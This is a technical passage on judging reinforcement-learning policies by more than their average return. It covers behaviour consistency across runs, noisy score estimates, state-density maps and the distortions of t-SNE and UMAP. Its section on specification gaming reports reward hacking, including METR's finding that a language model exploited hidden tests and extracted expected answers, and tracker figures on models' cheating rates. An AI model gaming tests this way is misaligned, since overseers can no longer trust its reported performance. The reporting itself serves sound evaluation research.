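Policies with equal returns but different behaviour are common in practice too. When Kanervisto and colleagues mapped their policies, many with the same average reward lay far apart. In *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026) measured such differences between runs of the same algorithm. They trained ten policies on each of 18 simulated control tasks, such as making a cheetah run or a pendulum swing up, with different random seeds and two million steps per policy. They did this with two versions of soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm whose policies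 output a bell curve over possible actions in each state. One version, MAD-SAC, also learns from data generated by a model of the environment.

To compare the ten policies, the researchers ran each one for 20 episodes and pooled the visited states. In every pooled state, they compared the bell curves of each of the 45 pairs of policies, using the symmetric Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

D = ½ [KL(π₁‖π₂) + KL(π₂‖π₁)],

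and then averaged over states and pairs. For a single action dimension and two curves with the same standard deviation σ, D equals (μ₁ − μ₂)²/2σ², where μ₁ and μ₂ are the centres of the curves. A divergence of 1 means that the centres are about 1.4 standard deviations apart, and a divergence of 100 means that they are about 14 apart, so the two policies almost never choose similar actions.

Under ordinary training, both algorithms earned high returns, but the divergence between runs was very large. The difference was also visible in the first 25 steps of three cheetah policies started from the same position. One began with a small hop, another walked, and the third made a medium-sized hop and then a larger jump.

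Hussing and colleagues' remedy relies on the temperature, α. SAC maximises reward plus α times the policy's entropy, a measure of how random its actions are. In an idealised version with a finite list of actions, the probability of each action is proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/α), so at a low temperature even a small difference in estimated return can make one action nearly certain. Suppose one run estimates the returns of "up" and "down" at 1.0 and 0.9, and another estimates them at 0.9 and 1.0. At α = 0.01, each run chooses the action with the higher estimate more than 99.99% of the time, and the divergence is about 10. At α = 0.1, that falls to 73% of the time, and the divergence is 0.46. Hussing and colleagues prove that if α is at least the largest disagreement between the two runs' estimates divided by a constant κ, the divergence cannot exceed 2κ.

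A training run has no access to other runs' estimates, but each run of these algorithms already trains two networks to estimate returns. The new method, Q-value expectile disagreement (QED), uses the disagreement between these two networks as a substitute for disagreement between runs. Across the 18 tasks, early disagreement within a run predicted later disagreement between runs fairly well (R² = 0.77). In each state, QED samples eight actions from the policy, measures how far the two estimates differ, and raises the temperature where they differ a lot. As the estimates converge, the temperature returns to its ordinary level.

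QED reduced the divergence about a hundredfold, and with a well-chosen setting it did not lower returns. Pushing the divergence down to about 1 lowered MAD-SAC's return by roughly 5% and SAC's by more than 10%. The confidence interval for return narrowed by up to half with MAD-SAC but not with SAC, because SAC's loss of performance came from individual runs that failed to learn. All the cheetahs trained with QED began with the same wide jump.

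Part of the fall in divergence could have been an artefact, because making both bell curves ten times wider without moving their centres also reduces D a hundredfold. The researchers therefore measured the distance between the actions that different policies took over 100 steps, and found a large drop there as well. Kanervisto and colleagues raise the further objection that some differences between actions have no effect on the environment, as when a robot tries to turn a joint beyond its limit. In one task the cheetahs' gaits were visibly different, so the differences in their actions did have an effect, though the researchers picked that task partly because QED worked reasonably well on it.

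QED makes one algorithm's runs more alike, but it doesn't make return a better description of a policy. On the fork, as the estimates for up and down became equal, both runs would move towards choosing each with equal probability at S, and their return would still be the same as Up's. Hussing and colleagues also ask when differences between runs are worth keeping, since many tasks have several valid solutions.

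### Scores that reward the wrong thing

In specification gaming, an agent earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described a well-known case in *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (2016). They trained an agent on the boat-racing game CoastRunners, which gives points for hitting targets along the course but none for making progress around it. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each turn to hit them just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way. It still scored about 20% more than human players on average, so someone who saw only the scores would have thought it was an excellent racer.

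This is a different fault from goal misgeneralisation, because the boat agent learned very well which behaviour was rewarded. The weighted sum put all of its weight on hitting targets, so time spent in the lagoon brought more reward than time spent finishing the race.

Evolutionary algorithms also find such gaps. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune, Misevic and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts from researchers. Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures to move quickly over the ground, but some grew tall and fell over, which gave them a high speed for as long as the test lasted. Peter Krčah wanted creatures that jump. He first rewarded the greatest height of a creature's centre of gravity and got towers that stood still. He then rewarded the height reached by the block that had started closest to the ground, and got tall creatures that toppled over and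 swung their feet into the air. In another experiment, a program for braking aircraft earned near-perfect scores by applying a force so large that the calculation overflowed and the simulator recorded almost no force.

Researchers submitted these anecdotes because they were striking, so the collection can't show how common the problem is. It can still illustrate how researchers discover the problem. Krčah's second score looked reasonable and produced numbers that looked like success, but he learned by watching the creatures that they hadn't succeeded.

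With recent language models, how cheating is scored can affect the result more than anything else. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its 50% time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person takes. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions contained exploits that revealed information about hidden tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. The table gives METR's time horizon estimates from one set of data.

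| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest figure is at least 23 times the lowest, although the model did the same things in each case. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, which is why the interval is so wide. METR usually counts them as failures, but that figure depends on how much of the cheating METR detected, and an agent that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged from the long-term trend and from benchmark results shared by OpenAI that the model was not far ahead of others.

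No single factor can correct scores for cheating, because agents cheat at very different rates. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. The highest rate that Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* quotes from the tracker is 62.8%, for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gray Swan, a security company, keeps its test items private, so outsiders can't easily check these figures. But if rates vary anything like this much, agents with equal scores can have very different rates of honest success. If two agents each appear to succeed in 80% of runs, one that cheats in 1% of runs must have succeeded honestly in at least 79%, while one that cheats in 60% may have done so in only 20%.

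### Noise in average returns

Even a well-designed score is uncertain when researchers estimate it from a sample. How much data they need depends on whether they are making a claim about one policy or about the algorithm that produced it. For a single saved policy, only the variation between episodes matters. If its returns have a standard deviation of 50, the average of 100 episodes has a standard error of 5, and more episodes reduce that error further.

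A claim about an algorithm also has to allow for variation between training runs. With m runs and n test episodes for each, the standard error of the overall average is

SE = √(σ_run²/m + σ_episode²/(mn)).

Suppose σ_run is 100 and σ_episode is 50. Five runs with 20 episodes each give a standard error of 45 and a 95% confidence interval of about ±125. Increasing the episodes per run to 2,000 barely changes the standard error, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from having only five runs. Twenty runs of 20 episodes reduce the standard error to 22.5 and the interval to about ±47.

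These numbers are not extreme. Hussing and colleagues note that on a task in which a one-legged robot has to hop, published averages for leading algorithms range from 250 to 500, with confidence intervals often half as large as the average. Henderson and colleagues, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning That Matters* (2017), trained the same algorithm ten times with the same settings and split the runs into two groups of five. The groups' average learning curves differed significantly, as if they came from two different algorithms.

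Common advice is to train more runs, publish an interval with every average, and limit the influence of outliers. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer, Castro and colleagues, 2021) recommends the interquartile mean, which is the average of the middle half of the scores, and the bootstrap for calculating the interval. In the bootstrap, the researcher draws a new sample of runs from the existing ones, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the average. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of these averages form the interval.

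The interquartile mean can hide failed runs because it leaves out the lowest and highest quarters of the scores. Suppose eight runs score 20, 30, 380, 400, 410, 430, 440 and 450. The ordinary mean is 320 and the interquartile mean is 405, which gives no sign that a quarter of the runs failed. Hussing and colleagues switched to the ordinary mean in one comparison because they wanted to see the runs that high fixed temperatures had ruined. Plotting every run, or the share of runs above each score, avoids having to choose between the two means.

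Scores are also easy to collect for thousands of policies, but the highest one will probably overstate that policy's true return. If 30,000 policies were equally good and each average had a standard error of 5, the highest average would still be about 20 points above the true value by luck. A researcher who picks the best checkpoint this way needs to test it again on fresh episodes before quoting its return.

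### Return distributions and extra rewards

The full distribution of returns describes behaviour better than the average alone. A policy that earns 50 in every episode has the same average return as one that earns 0 or 100 with equal probability, but the two carry different risks. The distribution can also distinguish between policies that have the same occupancy. For example, suppose an episode has two steps, each with a choice between a reward of 0 and a reward of 1. One agent tosses a coin at the first step and repeats its choice at the second, while another tosses a coin and then makes the opposite choice. Both take each action half the time at each step, so they have the same occupancy and average return, but the first earns either 0 or 2 and the second always earns 1.

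This helps most with questions about risk. It doesn't help on the fork, where all five policies earn exactly 1 in every episode and so have identical reward distributions.

A second reward, which gives the agent a separate point for entering u1, does better there. Up and Brittle Up then average 1, Down averages 0, and Coin and Alternating average ½. Coin and Alternating still have the same distribution of scores, half zeros and half ones, but the order of the scores separates them, because Coin would alternate perfectly over ten episodes only about once in 512 attempts. No reward can separate Up from Brittle Up in ordinary episodes that start from S.

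Extra scores are therefore useful, and they keep most of the advantages of reward. An engineer can record a walking robot's speed, energy use and falls for thousands of policies with little extra work. Counting completed laps would have immediately revealed the problem with the circling boat. But someone has to think of each score in advance, and Krčah's second attempt at rewarding jumps shows how easily a sensible new score can also fail to measure the intended behaviour.

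A full description also needs many scores. In the grid with 25 states, each independent reward removes at most one of the 75 dimensions, so ten typical returns still leave 65. Determining any possible occupancy takes 75 independent rewards. The simplest choice is for each reward to give a point for taking one particular action in one particular state. Each return is then proportional to an entry in the occupancy, so the list of returns records where the agent goes and what it does there. Like drawing a whole policy, this is impractical for the two-legged walker, whose state has 24 numbers.

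## Mapping the states an agent visits

Counting how often an agent visits each state takes less work than inventing a reward for every state. If the agent moves on a flat floor, a researcher can divide the floor into square cells, record the agent's cell at every step of many episodes, and divide each cell's count by the total number of steps. These shares make up the state density, and colouring each cell by its share produces a heatmap.

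Heatmaps suit mazes, simulated robots that consist of a single moving point, and video games with a map, because an agent's position in these environments reveals much of what it is doing. For instance, a heatmap of the boat in CoastRunners would show a bright ring in the lagoon and almost nothing along the racecourse.

Researchers can use heatmaps to compare a neural network with a set of rules without access to either implementation. Kanervisto and colleagues argue that if the environment stays the same, only the policy can change how often each state occurs. Chance also affects the measured frequencies, but less as episodes accumulate. An ordinary computer can compare the heatmaps of 30,000 policies in minutes, since with 100 cells per map, the 450 million pairs take about 45 billion subtractions.

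### Densities on the fork

The table gives the share of steps each policy spends in each state of the fork. It leaves out the goal because the episode ends there before the agent can act.

| Policy | S | u1 | u2 | l1 | l2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up, Brittle Up | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| Down | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Coin, Alternating (over many episodes) | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 |

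A simple way to compare two densities p and q is to add up the absolute differences,

D = Σ |p(s) − q(s)|,

as Kanervisto and colleagues did for policies on a small grid. D is 0 for identical densities and 2 for policies that have no state in common. Up and Down spend equal time at S and differ by 1/3 in each of the four route cells, so D is 4/3. Up and Coin differ by 1/6 in each of those cells, so D is 2/3. All three policies earn the same return, so the density reveals differences that reward missed.

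It also reveals slowness. On the upper route, the slow agent that goes forward only 1% of the time spends 99.5% of its steps in u1 and u2, and its D from Up is 0.66. The D between Up and Coin is almost the same, although Coin is fast and sometimes takes another route. Someone has to look at the maps to tell whether a difference comes from speed or route.

D between Coin and Alternating approaches 0 as the number of episodes grows. It averages about 0.05 after 100 episodes, because Coin's tosses rarely split evenly, and about 0.005 after 10,000. More data makes the two look more alike because the density does not record the order of events. Order can also be lost within an episode, since an agent that circles a pillar clockwise has the same heatmap of positions as one that circles it anticlockwise.

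Counting moves between cells instead of visits to cells would separate the two circling agents, but not Coin and Alternating, which differ only in how one episode relates to the next. Counting pairs of successive routes would separate those two. Coin produces each of the four possible pairs a quarter of the time, while Alternating produces only up-down and down-up, each half of the time, so D rises from 0 to 1. But the researcher would first have to suspect that the previous episode matters, and counting pairs squares the number of categories, so 100 cells give 10,000 possible moves.

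Some purposes don't require knowing the order in which an agent visited states. Kanervisto and colleagues borrowed their method from speaker recognition, where engineers can identify who is talking even when they treat the sounds in a recording as if they were independent.

Up and Brittle Up also have a D of 0, however many episodes the researcher records, because both maps are blank where the policies differ. In *Glyph-Based Visual Analysis of Q-Learning Based Action Policy Ensembles on Racetrack*, Groß, Klauck and colleagues mapped a policy's choices instead of its visits. Racetrack is a simple driving task on a grid, and the state is the car's position and velocity. For a chosen velocity, their program draws a symbol in each cell for the action the policy prefers there, whether or not the car ever reaches that cell. Such a map would show where Brittle Up differs from Up. However, the program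 has to query the policy in every state it draws, and Groß and colleagues say that inspecting the whole state space is impossible for a game like Go, which has about 10¹⁷¹ states.

### Similar rewards, different positions

In *Multi-Agent Interactions Modeling with Correlated Policies*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2020) used density plots to judge how well some agents had imitated others. They trained groups of demonstrators using reward, then trained imitators on 200 recorded episodes without showing them the reward. In the game Cooperative-communication, a speaker that cannot move tells a listener which of three landmarks to go to. In Keep-away, an agent tries to get close to a landmark while an adversary tries to push it away.

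The researchers recorded positions over 100 episodes of up to 50 steps. All methods began each episode from the same initial state, so different starts could not explain differences between the maps. They calculated the KL divergence between each group's positions and the demonstrators'. The table compares MA-GAIL, an existing imitation method, with CoDAIL, the researchers' own method, which also learns to predict what the other agents will do.

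| Agents | Reward, Cooperative-communication | Divergence | Reward, Keep-away | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrators | −24.56 | 0 | −18.82 | 0 |
| CoDAIL | −25.11 | 6.4 | −19.08 | 3.1 |
| MA-GAIL | −25.08 | 34.7 | −20.78 | 51.7 |
| Random | −247.61 | 217.5 | −47.09 | 191.3 |

In Cooperative-communication, the two imitators earn almost the same reward, but MA-GAIL's positions diverge from the demonstrators' more than five times as much as the other imitator's do. In Keep-away, the demonstrators and the CoDAIL agents both tend towards the lower right of the area, unlike the other imitators. Liu and colleagues conclude that reward is not the best measure of how well one group of agents imitates another.

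The order of these divergences is more trustworthy than their size. The rewards are averages over several training runs, while the divergences come from a single random seed. KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio of the first density to the second, so a value of 34.7 corresponds to a typical ratio of about 10¹⁵ if the logarithm is natural. A few positions where the second density is close to zero can produce such a value. On the fork, the KL divergence between Up and Down is infinite because Up visits cells where Down's density is exactly zero.

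The plots also don't show where the adversary was when the agent was at a particular spot, because they show the positions of all the agents together or of each agent alone. A density that kept this information would need four dimensions for two moving agents, and eight for the four agents in Predator-prey, another of the games.

### Too many cells

With ten bins per dimension, a table of states with d numbers each needs 10ᵈ cells. In Pendulum, the agent swings a rod upright and balances it. *Vizarel* (Deshpande and Schneider, 2020) lists three numbers in the state, the sine and cosine of the rod's angle and its angular velocity, so the table needs 1,000 cells. BipedalWalker's state has 24 numbers, so its table needs 10²⁴ cells. At four bytes per cell, that table would fill the memory of about 60 trillion computers with 64 gigabytes each.

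Kanervisto and colleagues tested binning as an alternative to their own method. It captured behaviour well and gave stable results in the smaller environments, but for BipedalWalker their program used up all 64 gigabytes of memory while building a table of moves between cells.

The problem is somewhat smaller than the number of cells implies, because many combinations can't occur. The squares of an angle's sine and cosine always add up to 1, so with bins of equal width, the pendulum can reach only 280 of its 1,000 cells. The walker's joints and body also constrain one another. A program can save memory by storing only the cells that the agent has visited, so 100,000 recorded steps need at most 100,000 entries.

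But sparse storage does not make the counts informative. Suppose the walker's states spread evenly over only 10¹² of the 10²⁴ cells, and a researcher takes two separate samples of 100,000 states from the same policy. The expected number of pairs of states, one from each sample, that fall in the same cell is 100,000² / 10¹², or 0.01. The samples almost certainly share no cells, so D between them is almost certainly 2, the largest possible value. The researcher therefore can't use D to tell whether two samples of this size came from the same policy or from different ones.

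A policy with a regular gait would return to some cells, but small differences would still put some similar states on opposite sides of a bin boundary. If two gaits differ by one-twentieth of a bin's width in every dimension, the chance that corresponding states fall into different cells is about 10% in two dimensions (1 − 0.95²) and about 71% in 24 dimensions (1 − 0.95²⁴).

Using only two bins per dimension reduces the walker's table to 2²⁴ cells, about 17 million, but then the map records only whether each number is high or low. A separate ten-bin histogram for each dimension takes just 240 numbers in total, but the histograms don't show which values occur together. If a walker's legs each spend half the time forward and half the time back, the histograms are the same whether it walks by moving its legs in opposition or hops by moving them together.

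### Smoothing the counts

Kernel density estimation avoids the hard boundaries between bins. It places a small bump, often a Gaussian bell curve, on every recorded state and averages the bumps:

p̂(s) = (1/n) Σ K(s − sᵢ).

Here n is the number of recorded states, sᵢ is one of them, and K is a bump of width h. Liu and colleagues estimated their densities this way. Narrow bumps give a spiky estimate that depends heavily on which states were sampled, while wide bumps blur real detail.

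For a smooth density, the squared error from blurring grows in proportion to h⁴. The squared error from chance is proportional to 1/(nhᵈ), because each bump covers a volume proportional to hᵈ and fewer states fall inside a smaller volume. Balancing the two errors makes the best width proportional to n^(−1/(4+d)) and the total squared error proportional to

n^(−4/(4+d)).

Halving the error therefore takes 2^((4+d)/4) times as much data, which is 2.8 times as much in two dimensions and 128 times as much in 24. Reducing it to a tenth takes about 32 times as much data in two dimensions and 10 million times as much in 24. These figures are too low, because the formula assumes independent samples, and successive states in an episode are very similar.

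Kernel density estimates also require a lot of computation. If two policies have a million recorded states each, evaluating one policy's density at all of the other's states takes a trillion kernel calculations. Kanervisto and colleagues ruled out kernel estimates because they expected to need millions of states per policy in games as complex as Atari's. They modelled visited states with a mixture of Gaussians instead.

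### Flattening the states onto a page

A researcher can plot the states in two dimensions instead of estimating a density in all 24. Principal component analysis (PCA) takes as its first axis the direction in which the recorded states vary most, and as its second the perpendicular direction in which they vary most after that. Two states can never be further apart in the plot than they are in the full space, so states that are far apart in the plot really are far apart, but states that overlap may differ greatly in a direction that PCA left out.

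t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding) tries to keep neighbours together. It converts the distance dᵢⱼ between states i and j into the probability that i would pick j as its neighbour,

p(j|i) = exp(−dᵢⱼ²/2σᵢ²) / Σ exp(−dᵢₖ²/2σᵢ²),

where the sum runs over all the states k other than i. The program chooses each width σᵢ so that every state has about the same effective number of neighbours. It then calculates similar probabilities from the distances on the page and moves the points until the two sets of probabilities match as closely as possible. UMAP (uniform manifold approximation and projection), a newer method, links each state to its nearest neighbours and arranges the page so that linked states lie close together.

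*ReLVis* (Saldanha, Praggastis and colleagues, 2019) uses PCA and UMAP to organise recordings of simple control tasks with states of 2 to 24 numbers. It uses PCA to draw each episode as a line, which preserves some of the order that a heatmap loses, then UMAP to place similar episodes near one another. In Pendulum, the researchers clicked on these lines to choose which episodes to watch, but they identified the strategies from the videos. They found three that succeeded: a single swing to the top, a double swing, and holding the rod steady when it started at the top. The double swing emerged earlier in training.

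### Zahavy's maps of Atari players

In *Graying the black box* (2016), Zahavy, Ben Zrihem and Mannor applied t-SNE to deep Q-networks trained to play Atari games from pixels. These agents use a neural network to estimate the values that Q-learning stores in a table. For each game, the researchers recorded 120,000 states and described each one by the 512 activations in the network's last hidden layer. They reduced these to 50 numbers with PCA, made a t-SNE map, and coloured it by features they had programmed for each game, such as the ball's position or the remaining oxygen. Clicking a point displayed its frame.

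In Breakout, three clusters contained states in which the agent was digging a tunnel through the left side of the wall. Once the agent entered these clusters, it stayed in them until it finished the tunnel, then moved to clusters in which the ball bounced above and below the bricks. Colouring the map by time also showed that the agent got stuck when few bricks remained. It kept returning to the same states because the ball was bouncing in a fixed pattern without hitting anything.

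The Seaquest map separated states mainly by oxygen level and by whether the submarine had collected a diver. The agent would have lost a life by surfacing completely without a diver, and it had learned not to do so. It never explored the bottom of the screen, unlike the nine submarines in the Atari Zoo that dived there and ran out of air. The Pacman map showed the agent collecting the four bonus bricks in a fixed order, and a separate chart of collection times supported this reading.

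The maps also helped with debugging. In several games, the opening states formed separate clusters with wrong value estimates. At the start of a game, the algorithm uses zeros in place of the missing earlier frames, and Zahavy and colleagues suggested representing those states differently.

These results are evidence against the claim that maps of states fail in complex environments, since Zahavy and colleagues learned a good deal about three agents that play from pixels. But they did not rely on t-SNE alone. They found that colouring the maps by features revealed patterns they could not otherwise see, and they acknowledged that programming those features takes manual effort. They also interpreted the clusters by hand. Repeating this for thousands of policies would be about as impractical as watching videos of them.

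Some of the conclusions also have firmer support than others. The recorded sequence of states directly supports the claim that the agent finishes the left tunnel before moving on, but it doesn't establish that the agent would dig elsewhere if someone blocked the left side. The conclusion that the Seaquest agent sometimes treats divers as enemies relies partly on saliency maps, so it needs a test like the ones Atrey and colleagues ran.

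### False gaps and hidden outliers

A t-SNE map can make barely separated groups look far apart. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) proves this using the fact that adding the same constant C to every squared distance does not change the map. Adding C multiplies the numerator and every term in the denominator of p(j|i) by exp(−C/2σᵢ²), which cancels.

Suppose the squared distance between states is 1 within each of two groups and 9 between the groups, so states in different groups are three times as far apart as states in the same group. Adding 1,000 to each squared distance gives 1,001 and 1,009. The distances are then 31.64 and 31.76, which differ by less than half a percent, but t-SNE can produce exactly the same picture. The order of each state's neighbours is also the same, so the map is right about which states are closest to each other, but it doesn't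 show whether the gap between the groups is large or tiny.

Bergam and colleagues also prove that tiny changes in the data can produce completely different maps. They generated several very different maps from 200 points that were all almost equally far apart. High-dimensional data often comes close to this. In another experiment, adding a single point made two clear clusters disappear from the map.

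A t-SNE map can hide outliers that matter to someone looking for failures. Bergam and colleagues prove that t-SNE can't show one point as extremely far from all the others, and in their experiments distant outliers often ended up inside ordinary clusters. If a driving agent crashes once in a very unusual state, the map could place that state among states from normal driving.

t-SNE can also hide real clusters. Earlier proofs guarantee that it separates groups that are compact and far enough apart, but *T-SNE Is Not Optimized to Reveal Clusters in Data* (Yang, Chen and Corander, 2021) found that real data often violates the proofs' assumptions. In some of its examples, t-SNE hid strong clusters, and improving the match between the two sets of probabilities could make the clusters less visible.

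Both t-SNE and UMAP can lose how groups are arranged relative to one another. *Class Angular Distortion Index for Dimensionality Reduction* (2026) tested them on artificial data in which one group surrounds another. Both methods separated the groups into blobs but lost the nesting. If two agents circle a pillar, one close to it and the other further out, their recorded positions have the same nested structure.

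It is less clear how far to trust neighbours on a UMAP map. *Ptolemy* (2026), which presents a map of data analyses, treats closeness as reliable but says that large distances show only that two items are unrelated, not by how much. It also warns that the projection may create empty regions. *Exploring Urban Land Use Patterns by Pattern Mining and Unsupervised Learning* (2026) measured the distortion for 100 cities with 54 combinations of settings and random seeds. The overlap between each city's ten nearest neighbours in the data and on the map was only 0.52 to 0.60 on a corrected scale. Rank correlations between the original distances and those on the map ranged from 0.52 to 0.73.

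The maps of cities scored better on trustworthiness, at 0.85 to 0.91. Trustworthiness penalises false neighbours more heavily the further away they really are, so most of the false neighbours were probably not very distant. Maps of game states could be better or worse, but a researcher can calculate the same measures for them.

t-SNE also distorts state densities. Because it gives every state about the same number of effective neighbours, it tends to spread out crowded regions and compress sparse ones. *DRtool* (2025) warns that cluster sizes can be unreliable in both t-SNE and UMAP. A cluster's area therefore doesn't indicate how much time the agent spends there, though the number of points in it does. To compare two policies, a researcher can put their states on one shared map and compare the share of each policy's points in each region. Positions on two separately made maps can't be meaningfully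 compared, because t-SNE and UMAP can place the same states anywhere on the page.

*A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) found that researchers commonly interpreted distances between clusters in projections that do not preserve those distances. A safer approach is to measure any interesting gap in the original data, before projection, look at the frames on both sides of it, and check whether it remains with another random seed.

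### Maps made with a learned encoder

For agents that play from images, an encoder can compress each frame before anyone counts or maps the states. The last hidden layer of Zahavy and colleagues' network, for example, reduced a stack of frames to 512 numbers that were useful for playing. A bug in the Breakout emulator sometimes let the ball through a tunnel that the agent had not finished digging. These states formed their own cluster, and the network assigned them values as high as those of states with a finished tunnel. Zahavy and colleagues took this as a sign that the network had encoded how the game works as well as what was on the screen.

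An encoder that predicts reward well can still lose differences in behaviour. On the fork, the number of steps left to the goal is enough to predict the best possible discounted return. An encoder that keeps only this number gives S the code 3, u1 and l1 the code 2, and u2 and l2 the code 1. Up and Down then both spend a third of their time at each code, and D between them falls from 4/3 to 0.

A fixed encoder always gives the same state the same code, but it may also give that code to other states, so encoding can reduce D but never increase it. If two policies have clearly different densities after encoding, and the sample is large enough, they visit different states. If their densities look alike, the policies may still visit different states that the encoder maps to the same codes.

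Training the encoder to reconstruct the image creates a different risk, because the encoder could ignore a few important pixels and still reconstruct almost the whole picture. Zahavy and colleagues note that a few pixels in Seaquest show whether the submarine has collected a diver, which determines whether it refills its air or loses a life when it surfaces. Eight such pixels would make up about 0.02% of a 33,600-pixel frame.

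To compare policies, the researcher has to use the same encoder for all of them, because the hidden units of separately trained agents don't correspond to each other. An encoder trained on only one agent's frames may produce unreliable codes when another agent reaches a part of the game that those frames don't show, so the training data should include frames from every agent.

Even a good encoder may leave too many dimensions for binning. If it compresses a frame to 32 numbers, ten bins per number make 10³² cells, which is 100 million times as many as for the walker. Kanervisto and colleagues also tried encoders that compress whole trajectories. These were slow to train on long episodes and performed poorly, which the researchers attributed to the difficulty of predicting future states.

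Probes can help check what an encoder has kept. If a probe can read the ball's position from the original frames but not from the codes, differences in how two agents handle the ball may not appear on the map. The researcher still has to think of testing for the ball, and an encoder that passes may have lost something else.

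## When the kinds of evidence disagree about the same policies

Up and Brittle Up have the same map of visited states but different tables of actions, and both the map and the tables are accurate. Other combinations are impossible. For instance, two memoryless policies that choose the same actions in every state of the same environment can't have different densities. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards A Unified Policy Abstraction Theory and Representation Learning Approach*, worked out many of these relationships by ordering descriptions of a policy from fine to coarse. One description is finer than another if policies that match on the finer one always match on the coarser one too. They prove this order for four descriptions:

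parameters → action probabilities → transitions → values.

A policy's transitions are the probabilities P^π(s′|s) of moving from each state s to each state s′ when the policy chooses the actions. Its values V^π(s) are the average returns it would earn starting from each state s.

### Why the order holds

Networks with the same design and parameters compute the same action probabilities. The next step follows from the formula for transitions,

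P^π(s′|s) = Σ π(a|s) P(s′|s, a),

where the sum runs over the actions. The environment fixes P(s′|s, a), so two policies with equal action probabilities also have equal transitions. If the reward depends only on the state, the values satisfy

V^π(s) = R(s) + γ Σ P^π(s′|s) V^π(s′).

Each state has one such equation. If two policies have equal transitions, their equations are identical. For γ below 1 these equations have only one solution, so the policies also have equal values.

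None of these steps works in reverse. Many weight settings give the same policy. Two robots that press a joint against its limit, one gently and one hard, take different actions but produce the same transitions. Up and Down have different transitions at S but earn the same return from every state.

The last step of the proof depends on the condition on reward. If the environment deducts a point for pressing hard, the two robots still have the same transitions, but their values differ. Zhang and colleagues consider such cases uncommon. Often a reward that seems to depend on the action really depends on the state the action leads to, like the point for reaching the goal on the fork, and a researcher can rewrite it as a property of that state. A penalty for energy use can't always be rewritten this way, but it breaks the order only if it differs between two actions with the same effect.

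The table shows how many policies remain distinct under each description in three small environments that Zhang and colleagues tested. The last row gives these counts for the 32 deterministic policies on the fork, which has two actions in each of five states.

| Environment | Policies | Distinct sets of transitions | Distinct sets of values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nchain | 19,683 | 81 | 63 |
| Upworld | 19,683 | 8,748 | 161 |
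| Random | 243 | 108 | 82 |
| Fork | 32 | 32 | 13 |

In Nchain, most differences between policies have no effect on where the agent goes. In Upworld, many policies move differently but earn the same.

### Density and values do not form a single chain

An agent's implementation belongs at the fine end of this order. Its return belongs near the coarse end, because the return from S is just one entry in the list of values. Zhang and colleagues rank state density between transitions and values in a table, but their proof doesn't cover it, and the fork shows that the ranking fails for a density recorded from one starting state. Up and Brittle Up have the same density from S, but with a discount factor of 0.9, Up earns 0.9 from l1 and Brittle Up earns 0, so equal densities don't guarantee equal values. Up and Down have the same values but different densities.

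Transitions therefore determine both the density from S and the values of all states, but neither of these determines the other. With discounting and a reward that depends only on the state, each determines the return from S. On the fork, the 32 deterministic policies have six different densities, 13 different sets of values and two different returns. Recording a separate density from every possible starting state would also determine the values, because the value of each state is a sum of rewards weighted by the density from that state.

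Neither recorded episodes nor a density from S determines values everywhere, but the episodes preserve the order of events. This scheme doesn't include Alternating, because Zhang and colleagues' definitions cover only policies without memory.

### Three distances on the same grids

The order covers only whether two policies match. Measures can also disagree about the size of a difference, as Kanervisto and colleagues showed in three 5-by-5 grid worlds. They ran deterministic policies for 10,000 episodes each and calculated three distances between them. Return distance is the difference in average reward, and an agent earned more the sooner it reached the goal. Action distance adds up |π₁(a|s) − π₂(a|s)| over the four directions in every cell, whether or not the agents go there. State distance is D, the summed difference between the two policies' densities.

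In one world, random moves replace a growing share of the agents' own moves. When every move is random, the two policies have the same effect, so their state distance falls to zero, but their action distance stays the same because their rules still differ. In the doorway world, a small difference in actions leads to very different behaviour, so action distance understates the difference in behaviour. In the world with unreachable states, action distance includes differences that can't affect any episode. Return distance is zero in all these worlds whenever two policies reach the goal equally quickly.

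The fork can reproduce all three situations. In the table, "random" means that the environment replaces that share of actions with a choice between the two available ones, each equally likely. The return is undiscounted.

| Pair | Random actions | Return distance | Action distance | State distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up and Down | none | 0 | 2 | 1.33 |
| Up and Down | 50% | 0 | 2 | 0.73 |
| Up and Down | 100% | 0 | 2 | 0 |
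| Up and Brittle Up | none | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Up and Brittle Up | 1% | 0 | 4 | 0.79 |

In action distance, Brittle Up is twice as far from Up as Down is, because it differs from Up in two states and Down differs in only one. In state distance, Brittle Up and Up are identical until the environment adds a little randomness. With 1% random actions, Brittle Up enters the lower route in only about one episode in 200, but then spends an average of 400 steps there, so over many episodes the lower route accounts for two-fifths of its steps. States that look unreachable in a test without randomness may matter a great deal once an agent's actions sometimes go wrong.

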